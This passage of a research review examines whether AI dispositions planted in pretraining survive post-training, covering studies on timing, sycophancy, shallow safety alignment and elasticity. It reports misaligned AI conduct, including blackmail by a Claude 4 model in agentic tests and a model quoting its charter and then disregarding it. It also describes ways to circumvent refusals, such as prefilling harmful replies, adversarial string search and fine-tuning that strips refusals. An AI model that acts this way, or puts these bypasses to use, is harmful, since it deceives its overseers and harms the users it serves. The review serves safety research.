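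Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without contradictory examples. The researchers trained a different model by rewarding correct assignments in cases where both motives led to the same answer. After fine-tuning on such cases, the charter copy had been 34 points more likely than a control to follow the charter. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both copies mostly chose the cheapest crew.

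The calculation above would not predict this, since the rewards favoured neither motive. One possible reason is that finding the lowest price is easier than applying several rules in order. A model that tries both approaches would earn rewards more reliably with the easier one, so reinforcement learning would strengthen that approach. When allowed to reason in writing, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

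Most of these conditions had only one training run, and an invented shipping business is very different from honesty or concern for people. The contradictory examples also used the same task as the test, so they had an advantage over documents that only described it. Still, post-training data for real models contains mistakes and badly designed rewards, and a planted disposition that 164 examples can reverse would be weak protection against them.

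### Connecting the assistant to a planted character

Post-training may also leave a planted disposition intact but give the assistant a different character. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments to about 10% of their pretraining documents. The comments were written as a fictional assistant judging the text according to a written constitution. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of this material.

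They then fine-tuned it on conversations in which the assistant spoke in the same voice and expressed the same values. In moral dilemmas the training didn't cover, it chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model with the same fine-tuning. In a smaller version, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the advantage was only about 2 points.

The improvement in these dilemmas appeared only if the fine-tuning matched the planted character. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on the same questions with the original answers from public datasets, the pretraining gave little benefit. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, that post-training selects which of them becomes the assistant, and that the original answers selected a different character from the planted one.

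Some of the planted material reached the assistant even without matching fine-tuning examples. When the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a given article of the constitution, the model still cited that article at 21% of the usual rate on average, whereas a model without the planted comments never did. All of this post-training was fine-tuning, and the researchers list whether the material survives reinforcement learning as an open question.

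In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to use planted material to contain bad behaviour. They trained a model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens of documents saying that AIs misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode, marked by an invented token. They then fine-tuned it on harmful financial, medical and sporting advice, with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. The first model also kept harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German.

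However, the result did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion weights from the same family, and prompts that resembled the fine-tuning prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. An ordinary instruction to give dangerous advice, included during fine-tuning, worked at least as well as the documents.

### What existing models inherit

Another approach is to look for inherited tendencies that nobody planted. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice. In anchoring, for example, a model that is first asked "Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?" may then choose a higher figure than it otherwise would. The researchers measured each bias as the difference between a model's answers with and without such a cue, on a scale from −1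 to 1.

One study fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, with three random seeds for every combination. When compared on 32 biases, the resulting models grouped more clearly by their pretraining than by their instruction data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on the same two datasets.

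A bias can come mainly from pretraining even if the base model hardly shows it. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, the base versions of OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero. After each was fine-tuned on its own instruction data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues think pretraining leaves latent biases that fine-tuning brings out. A developer who tested only the base model would have missed them.

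The two models differ in much more than their pretraining data. T5 also has a different architecture and more weights, so "pretraining" here includes every difference between the two base models. The researchers also used a fine-tuning method that makes limited changes to the weights, which may have helped the original tendencies survive. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 and Mistral went through full fine-tuning.

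Sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion without good reason, shows a more complicated pattern. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models, spanning early pretraining to release. Each trial began with a short moral story, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model changed the verdict than it did after a neutral remark.

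Before post-training, most models were already more likely to change a verdict when given an opposing opinion. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, an opposing opinion initially raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points. The effect grew to 59 points within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data was added. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, the effect stayed small until fine-tuning. Across the models, post-training typically changed the average effect by about 11 points, in either direction. So sycophancy often predates preference training, but it does not always come from ordinary web text.

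The average hides a large change in *which* questions a model gives way on. To measure this, Huang and Cai predicted how strongly the released model would yield on each question, using an earlier checkpoint. They began with the earlier checkpoint's answers when nobody had disagreed with it, then added its pattern of yielding and calculated

I = 1 − SSE(answers without pressure + pattern of yielding) / SSE(answers without pressure)

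where SSE is the sum of squared prediction errors on questions kept out of the fitting. If the pattern of yielding cuts the error from 100 to 15, I is 0.85. If it does not help, I is 0.

The typical base model had an I of 0.03, so its pattern was almost no help in predicting the released model's. The pattern formed during fine-tuning and preference training. In one 8-billion-weight model, the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error. A different model that other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19%.

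For example, two assistants built on the same Llama base responded very differently to a user who thought the act in the peanut story was acceptable. The chance of a changed verdict rose from 12% to 94% in one and from 49% to 60% in the other.

Models that went from the base model to reinforcement learning without fine-tuning kept more of their earlier pattern (I between 0.33 and 0.94 on a measure that combined several kinds of pressure), possibly because the reinforcement learning rarely involved a user who disagreed. Huang and Cai did not control what the models trained on, so they can say when a pattern appeared but not what caused it.

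The apparent conflict between the findings on cognitive bias and sycophancy may come from what each study compared. Itzhak and colleagues compared average scores for many biases across very different base models. Huang and Cai compared results on individual questions about one tendency, often among models with the same base. A base model could influence how biased the models trained from it are overall, while post-training determines which questions the bias appears on.

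### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In OpenAI's conversational tests, the copy with good examples did modestly better than the copy with none, but the copy with bad examples did about as well as the one with good examples. Salience could therefore explain some of the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues had no equivalent group with stories about bad AIs, so salience could explain some of their improvement too.

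The models also differed in how much they could improve. The ordinary model that Tice and colleagues trained chose badly about a third of the time even after post-training, and the email agents that Li and colleagues started with did so more than half the time. OpenAI's models already did much better on the two-option questions, so there was less for any documents to improve.

A more important difference is what post-training covers. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining wherever its safety training has gaps. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of that training used conversations without tools, but the blackmail occurred in tasks with tools. In one test, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to the name. On this account, planted dispositions matter most in situations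 that developers did not anticipate, and a few relevant training examples can replace those dispositions.

OpenAI's result fits this account less well. Its models had no safety training, so the gap was as wide as it could be, yet the planted difference still faded in realistic tests. Most of the conversational scores improved during reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, and the researchers judged that this training had more effect than the documents. Perhaps long practice in careful reasoning changes how a model approaches any problem, including moral ones. Or perhaps the documents never affected realistic behaviour, so reinforcement learning had nothing to remove.

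Testing the three copies just before reinforcement learning, on the same conversations and agentic tasks, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the copies already behaved alike, the documents had failed to plant a general disposition. If they differed then and converged later, reasoning training had removed a disposition that the documents had planted. The researchers could also give all three copies two versions of the same safety training, one with examples that fit both good and bad motives and one with a few hundred examples that fit only the good one. If the planted difference survived the first version but not the second, the result from the invented shipping business would apply to behaviour that matters.

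## Does it matter when in pretraining a disposition is planted?

If dispositions have an early critical period, training on the same documents should affect a model's dispositions more early in pretraining than late. But the most recent training data could instead have the most influence.

### Throughout, in midtraining or at the very end

Tice and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, and varied when in training the documents appeared. Their main models trained on 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread throughout base training. Others trained on only 500 million tokens of them, either during midtraining (the last 9% of base training) or in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens after midtraining. The other half of the text in that extra stage was ordinary midtraining text.

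The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on questions the documents covered, with no system prompt after post-training.

| When the model read the documents | Good AIs: base model | Good AIs: after post-training | Bad AIs: base model | Bad AIs: after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
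| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Extra final stage | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, documents introduced later had larger effects in both directions, even though the late versions used only an eleventh as much synthetic text. This also held for questions the documents did not cover. If there were an early critical period, we would expect the earlier documents to have the larger effects.

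Post-training changed the ranking. The model trained on text about good AIs throughout now had the lowest rate, but it led the final-stage model by only 2 points, and that lead disappeared when the system prompt told the models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" (9.3% and 9.4%). The model trained on this text throughout kept 61% of its original advantage over the ordinary model, compared with 45% for the final-stage model and 28% for the midtraining model.

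Longer exposure may therefore produce a more durable tendency, but this could be because the model read eleven times as much, rather than because it started early. Among models trained on text with most other discussion of AI removed, the ranking also depended on the system prompt. Exposure in the final stage did better than exposure throughout when there was no system prompt (11.9% against 15.6%), but worse with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt (12.4% against 7.3%).

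The two late versions used equal amounts of synthetic text, but it made up about 1% of midtraining and 50% of the final stage. The versions therefore differed in concentration as well as timing, and concentrated text might have a stronger effect than the same text spread thinly, whenever the model is trained on it.

A larger problem is that no model was trained on the documents only at the beginning. The models trained on them throughout continued to see them until the end of midtraining, so it is unclear what the early documents contributed. They may have contributed little, since the base models usually reached their final misalignment rates early in midtraining. A late stage is also more practical for developers because it can be applied to an existing base model. It lowered the average score on seven capability tests by about 2 percentage points, compared with 4 points for good examples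 throughout.

### When to start on safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point more finely. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Three models switched from text with no harmful material to a mixture with safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth never switched, which the researchers call a 100% start.

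The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refused a harmful request. The researchers also scattered a special tag through harmful text. To make its answers safer, the model can then keep ten candidate continuations as it generates and repeatedly discard the half most likely to produce the tag next.

The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. They tested the base models, then tested them again after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on demonstrations, including some refusals), and once more after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can weaken a model's refusals.

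| Model tested | Safest start, ordinary generation | Safest start, safety-aware generation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |

Sam and colleagues give the attack success rates only as graphs. The graphs' axes run to about 35% for base models, 6% after instruction tuning and 60% after fine-tuning on mathematics, which suggests that the mathematics fine-tuning undid much of the protection in the worst-affected models. The differences between starting points were also clearest after this fine-tuning.

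Safety-aware generation probably favours the earliest start because it relies on the model recognising what the tag goes with, and a model that starts at 0% has the most practice. But when an algorithm searched for character strings that would make each model comply, models using safety-aware generation resisted best if they had started at 20% or 60%. With ordinary generation, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

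Sam and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from safe text using the activity in a model's last layer. The classifier worked best on models that had received the safety data, including the tags, from the start of pretraining, even though a later start made the base models safer in ordinary use.

An earlier start also means more safety data, as the researchers acknowledge. The 0% model trained on the mixture for 600 billion tokens and the 60% model for 240 billion. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since a start at 20% sometimes beat a start at 0%, but an early critical period doesn't explain that result either. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from training on ordinary text before it learns about harm.

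All three models that received safety data kept receiving it until pretraining ended, so the study compares longer and shorter exposure, much like the comparison between models trained on text about AIs throughout pretraining and those trained on it only late. The error margins reflect repeated sampling from the same models rather than repeated pretraining, so the small differences between neighbouring starting points could be due to chance.

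### The last text before post-training

The best evidence for the influence of recent data comes from Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took a copy of OLMo-2-1B that had been trained on 49 billion tokens and continued its pretraining on six kinds of text, for 500 million tokens each. One branch trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. The other four trained on differently filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational material, or writing about norms and AI conduct.

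All six then received the same fine-tuning on demonstrations, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed by the same preference training for helpfulness. Lu and colleagues measured how much of the refusal behaviour the preference training removed:

E = R_before − R_after

where R is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. Measuring the loss, rather than the final rate, separates a model that resists change from one that simply started higher.

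Before preference training, the web and safety branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Preference training then cut the web branch's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety branch's by 24.0. With reinforcement learning, both branches learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers about equally well, but the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by 6.1.

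A test of behaviour before preference training would have missed this difference. The safety text made the refusals the model learned afterwards harder to remove, but it did not make the model more likely to refuse. Copying explicit refusal phrases probably does not explain this, because the writing about norms contained more of them than the safety text did and gave no consistent protection.

To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders.

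| Test of refusal | Points lost, safety text last | Points lost, safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The branch that started with the safety text lost about as much refusal as branches that were never trained on it. Just 500 million tokens of web text, about 1% of the model's training so far, had removed most of the benefit.

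This comparison holds both content and quantity equal, which the studies of Tice and Sam did not, but it covers a very short stretch of training. Both branches were trained on the safety text after 49 billion tokens of other material, and its position differed between them by only 500 million tokens. The comparison shows that an effect can fade quickly, but not whether the same text would have had a larger effect at the start of pretraining.

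Another result from Lu and colleagues looks more like a sensitive period. They trained checkpoints of different ages on the 500 million tokens of web or safety text, always just before post-training. At 49 billion tokens, the safety text reduced the loss of refusal by 9.1 points. At 504 billion, it reduced the loss by 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and at 4 trillion by about 0.5. The safety text came last every time, so fading cannot explain why it had less effect on older checkpoints.

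Lu and colleagues describe this as an effect of relative dose, because 500 million tokens is 1% of the earlier training at the youngest checkpoint and about 0.01% at the oldest. In a separate test on the youngest checkpoint, 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none. This fits their description, though any effect would shrink at a small enough dose. Their description is also close to saying that older models are less susceptible, since it implies that they need proportionally more text for the same effect.

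Giving the oldest checkpoint 40 billion tokens of safety text, again 1%, could distinguish a sensitive period from a closed critical period. If the protection returned, older models would be harder to influence this way but could still be influenced.

The safety text also protected a rather indiscriminate disposition. The safety branch refused more requests that were borderline but harmless too, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' outputs were.

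### Seeing post-training data in advance

Another way to make later training last is to include some of its data in pretraining. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained small models in three stages. In one experiment, they trained the models on 10 billion tokens of general web text, then on texts about music, then on texts about chemistry. They tested how much the models retained about music at the end.

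The researchers varied how much of the music text they mixed into pretraining, from none to all of it, then trained every model on music until it stopped improving. The models were then about equally good at music, but after training on chemistry, those that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. A similar benefit appeared when the post-training data was instructions instead of music, and in models with a billion weights as well as 135 million.

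Some of the models in this experiment had trained on more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model trained on each music text exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. Moving music texts into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training. But the models that retained the most music after training on chemistry had trained on at least some of the music texts in pretraining. The researchers conclude that it is best to split the music texts between the two stages.

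They explain the benefit with a linear network, where a feature that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose a feature appears only in the music texts, with strength β, and these texts make up a fraction α of the pretraining data. Its effective strength during pretraining is

αβ

With β at 50 and α at 2%, the music feature's effective strength is 1. If pretraining lasts long enough to learn every feature stronger than 0.5, the network learns the music feature, and post-training can build on it. Without any music in pretraining, the effective strength is zero, so post-training has to adapt features that other subjects also use, and later training on chemistry overwrites them. Chemistry texts do not activate the separate music feature, so training on them does not change it.

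The explanation may apply less well to dispositions. It requires that later training never activate the protected feature, but a disposition such as honesty matters in many situations, so almost any later training could affect it. A tendency that shows only in rare situations, such as when the context indicates that the model will be replaced, might be better protected.

Here too, "early" means before post-training, not early within pretraining. Feng and colleagues mixed the music into the general text and did not test whether its timing within pretraining mattered. During post-training, adding a little general text or randomly switching off units also reduced later forgetting in the smaller models. The later stages were all ordinary fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to preference training or reinforcement learning.

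### What counts as early?

Researchers have studied the course of pretraining most closely in Pythia, a family of open models trained on 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) describes a common way to divide this training into phases. Representations change quickly between about steps 1,000 and 10,000. Most benchmark improvement comes between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and progress then slows. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the boundaries fall at roughly 2, 21 and 210 billion tokens.

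Researchers call the middle phase the "critical learning phase", but the name refers to when the model improves most, not to a critical period like the one in kittens.

Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models on the same texts in different orders. They sorted the texts by how early in life people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are, and compared these orders with a random one. They fitted a statistical model to 14 measurements of the weights in their smallest models. These models went through the same set of phases whatever the order of the texts, but the time they spent in each phase differed.

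The order did affect some skills. Starting with texts with less varied verbs improved accuracy on one type of grammar question by about 9 percentage points on average, though not in the model with 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most three" by about 14 points. These are signs of path dependence, but they don't show that early text matters more, because moving some texts earlier moves others later. Sorting also changed the point in training at which the models saw code, web pages and scientific abstracts. Differences in training stability mostly shrank in larger models, much as primacy bias did in wider image networks.

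Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, instead asked which updates bring a model closest to its final weights. If θ_t is the list of weights before update t and θ* is the final list, an update's contribution is

‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_{t+1}‖²

In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, training examples contributed most on average around step 40,000, a little over a quarter of the way through training. Near the end, 8% to 10% of the examples pushed the model away from its final weights. Texts about literature contributed relatively more early on, and scientific and technical texts relatively more later.

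The late decline is partly an artefact of the measure, because a step of a given size counts for less as a weight nears its final value. If a weight ends at 1, moving it from 0.2 to 0.3 contributes 0.8² − 0.7² = 0.15, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 contributes only 0.01. The low contribution at the start is more informative, since the model was then furthest from its final weights and a step toward them would have counted most. Still, the measure is a distance between weights, not behaviours, so it does not show when a disposition is easiest to plant.

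The studies of timing also differ widely in how much text they use for pretraining, so a late intervention in one can come after fewer tokens than an early intervention in another. In Lu and colleagues' main experiment, the "final" text came after 49 billion tokens, which would fall within the first tenth of pretraining for Tice's models. Sam's start at 20% came after 120 billion.

Timing may be better measured by what the model has already learned. A model can hardly acquire a tendency to deceive its developers before it has representations of deception, of developers and of itself as an AI. If each feature has its own critical period, as the experiments with linear networks suggest, the important time for such a disposition could come well into pretraining. Nobody has yet tested this by tracking when these representations form and planting documents just before and just after they do.

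### Recency, primacy and the missing experiment

It helps to separate how easily a model acquires a tendency from how well the tendency survives. As a rough approximation,

final effect = d · s(t) · r(n)

where d is the amount of planted text, s(t) is the model's susceptibility at time t, and r(n) is the share of the effect that remains after n tokens of later training. A critical period implies that s is high early on and then falls. Recency implies that r falls as n grows.

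Both can be true. Lu and colleagues' order test changed the model's age very little, so it mainly measured r, which fell steeply. Their comparison of older and younger checkpoints kept the time before post-training the same, so it mainly measured s, which also seemed to fall. Suppose an early dose has an effect of 10 and a dose given just before post-training has an effect of 5. If a tenth of the early effect and all of the late effect survive until post-training begins, the late dose is then five times as effective, even though the model was more susceptible early on.

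The evidence so far is stronger for recency than for primacy. Late documents affected Tice's base models most, and safety text worked better when it came last. The evidence for primacy is weaker because it comes mainly from exposures that were longer as well as earlier. But the rough formula assumes that early and late tendencies fade at the same rate. An early tendency might fade more slowly if later learning builds on it, and none of these experiments could detect that.

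A direct test would plant the same disposition at different points in pretraining, then give every model the same long training afterward. For example, researchers could insert the same 5 billion tokens of documents after 20, 200 or 400 billion tokens of pretraining, always at the same concentration and learning rate. Each model would then train on the same 200 billion tokens of ordinary text and go through the same post-training. Each insertion point would also need a control model trained without the planted documents, because models trained on more tokens may behave differently anyway.

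With three training runs for each condition, the experiment would require 18 models. At a billion weights each, they would together need about as much computing as two of the models Tice and colleagues trained. If there is an early critical period, the documents planted after 20 billion tokens should leave the largest difference from the control. If only recency matters, all three differences should be about the same size, and perhaps close to zero.

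## Does post-training change only the surface of a model?

People often say that post-training changes only the surface of a model, because a disposition deliberately trained into it can disappear from its behavior in one situation and remain in another. The claim can mean that post-training adds very little information to what the model already holds, that it alters only a few of the model's internal parts, or that further training can easily undo its effects.

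A change can be superficial in one of these ways but not the others. For example, changing a bank account's password alters only one entry in a database, but a thief who loses access can't easily reverse it.

### How little information is enough

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 prompts and good responses, about 750,000 tokens, without preference training or reinforcement learning. People then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of an older OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

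Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with people.

The test favoured the hypothesis, because a clear, well-organised answer can please a rater even if it is wrong. LIMA's behaviour was also less reliable than its style. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

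*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) separated style from reasoning by examining the errors that models made after different amounts of fine-tuning. Formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples. Reasoning kept improving, and performance roughly followed

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is performance, D the number of examples and b a constant for the task. If b were 10, ten times as many examples would raise performance by about a quarter. Models could also learn to use facts that were newer than their pretraining data. On this evidence, post-training teaches more than format.

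Part of the disagreement comes from the words "knowledge" and "format", which nobody had defined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with the length of a computer program. They imagine a program that can use a pretrained model and must reach a certain score on a task. The complexity of the task is the length of the shortest such program:

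C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score of P_θ on T ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the required score, θ the model's weights and P_θ the program P with access to those weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one with a pretrained model.

There is no general method for finding the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones of three kinds. Some contained a prompt with a few worked examples, others contained a compressed set of training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them, and the longest contained a small set of additional weights. The researchers used the model's own predictions to compress the text. A token with a predicted probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten, so the length of the compressed text comes mainly from tokens the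 model predicts poorly.

The programs were very short. The base models scored between 3% and 30% on school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, a 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph, raised it to 78.4%. For the 7-billion-weight version, a program of 3,992 bits raised the English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The best scores for following instructions required programs of a little over a megabyte.

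Reaching a model's best score could take a much longer program. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, stopped improving at mathematics only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the figure was about 625 kilobytes. But once the developers had post-trained these models, making the program longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. The developers had included training data for both tests in post-training, which may account for some of the effect. All these lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

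### Why a short description can change so much

Changing one word in a chess program can make it pick the move with the lowest score instead of the highest. This changes almost every move and turns a strong player into one that plays to lose. Such a small edit is enough because the program can already evaluate positions, and losing on purpose takes the same skill as winning.

Something similar may hold for dispositions if, as Minder and colleagues think, post-training selects one of the many characters that a model learned to imitate in pretraining. Picking one of a million characters takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, but the choice affects everything the model writes afterwards. A disposition could therefore be one of the easiest things to change. This would help explain how, in the invented shipping business, 164 examples overturned a motive planted with 190 million tokens.

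Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured programs for skills, so applying their result to dispositions is an inference. If that inference is right, post-training can be "superficial" in this sense whether the change in behaviour is large or small, lasting or brief. Selecting a bad character also need not take more bits than selecting a good one.

### Old machinery under new behaviour

The idea that post-training leaves most of a model's internals unchanged draws on several older findings. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base versions on harmful requests. The two differed mainly in the first few tokens of the reply, where the chat model begins to refuse. Base models usually went on to refuse if they were given the opening of a refusal, and chat models often completed a harmful answer that had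 been started for them.

That safety training mostly changes the opening words of a reply can be explained simply by the training loss. Once a reply begins with "I cannot", a base model already gives a high probability to a polite refusal, so the later tokens add little to the loss and produce almost no gradient. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made its safety harder to circumvent. The shallowness therefore came largely from the choice of examples and was not a fixed limit on what post-training can do.

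Other researchers examined what fine-tuning changes inside a model. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning small models often left an old ability in place and added a thin "wrapper" that hid it. Removing a few neurons could bring the ability back. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that preference training stopped GPT-2 from producing toxic text but hardly changed the parts of the network that promote toxic words. Small changes elsewhere kept the network's activity away from those parts, and the researchers could restore the toxic text by making them easier to trigger.

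These experiments used models that are small or several generations old, and more recent results are less clear-cut. If post-training only redirected the final output, training the output layer alone should be enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of the smaller Olmo 3 for mathematics, and it performed far worse than other methods of similar length. At least for reasoning, adaptation has to change deeper layers of the network too.

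For safety, the last layer may matter more. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, studied what happens when ordinary fine-tuning weakens a chat model's refusals. In several parts of the network, they picked out the 1,000 weights that the original post-training had changed most. They measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether new training examples pushed these weights back towards their base-model values.

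In one component of the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the examples with the largest gradients scored 0.276, compared with 0.244 for typical examples. In the middle layers, both groups scored close to zero and did not differ. A Llama model with 8 billion weights showed a similar but weaker pattern, in different components. The result suggests that later training most readily reverses earlier safety training in the last layer. It does not show that post-training left the middle layers unchanged, and Bach and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

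### When behaviour matches but the inside does not

Two models can also produce similar output while differing in what they are inclined to produce. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received the same amount of misaligned data in pretraining, on either a "balanced" or an "imbalanced" schedule. All were then fine-tuned only on aligned examples. Afterwards, both kinds of model wrote well-aligned text when they generated freely. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to a misaligned completion in situations that triggered the rules from training. This probability had been similar for both kinds before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was clearly higher in the models trained on the balanced schedule.

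Sampled text is a weak test for rare behaviour. If a misaligned completion has a 2% probability, only about a third of 20-text samples will contain one. The experiment also avoids a problem in several studies of when to plant a disposition, where the earlier exposure was also longer. This one kept the amount of exposure equal, so the schedule must have made the difference.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, asked whether long shared training erases the differences that earlier training leaves inside a network. He made pairs of small image networks with identical starting weights. One network in each pair trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then on 5 to 9 for ten. The other trained on the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits in the same sequence.

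To compare the networks, Mutlu used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two layers agree about which images are similar. It is 1 for perfect agreement. He averaged it over two of the deeper layers and subtracted the result from 1:

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂)/2

In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks exceeded 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other after at most 10,000 shared updates. At that point, the average H for these pairs was still 0.139. In a separate run with five pairs, H was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000, which is roughly ten times as many updates as in the two earlier phases combined. The rise may be due to chance, but the difference was clearly not fading.

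The two networks' behaviour had converged less than their accuracy suggests. After 50,000 updates they were wrong on about 1.5% and 1.7% of the test images. They disagreed on 2.9% of the images, close to the roughly 3.2% expected if they had no mistakes in common, so most of their mistakes were on different images. Two language models with the same score on a safety test could likewise fail on different requests.

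The internal difference did little to limit what the networks could be used for. Mutlu froze them and trained a new classifier on one layer of each. With 25 examples per digit, the network first trained on digits 0 to 4 did about one point better than the other. With 500 examples the gap was less than a tenth of a point, so both networks held much the same information, arranged differently.

Lost plasticity may explain part of the trace. When Mutlu used units that still pass on a weak signal where ordinary units output zero, H after 50,000 updates was 0.115 instead of 0.155. It was lower in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few to be sure.

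The main gap in the study is that it did not compare networks that learned the digits in the same order but with differently shuffled images. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight early in training could send two copies of a network to different solutions, so some of the difference that Mutlu measured may be ordinary divergence unrelated to the order of the tasks. The networks were also tiny, and recognising digits involves nothing like a disposition. The experiment does show that equal accuracy, even after long identical training, is poor evidence that two networks have become the same inside.

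### Does a post-trained model spring back?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of why post-training is easy to undo. They use the term "elasticity" for a post-trained model's tendency to return towards its pretrained state, like a stretched spring.

The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text, so lowering the training loss is the same as compressing the data better. Ji and colleagues treat the finished model as a compressor of all its data at once, with limited capacity and with each dataset weighted by its size. They argue that when a little new data is added, the model has to fit some of the earlier data less well. Overall compression worsens least if the model loses its fit to the smaller dataset, which is the post-training data.

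Under these assumptions, the loss of fit to each dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

|D₁| · Δ₁ = |D₂| · Δ₂

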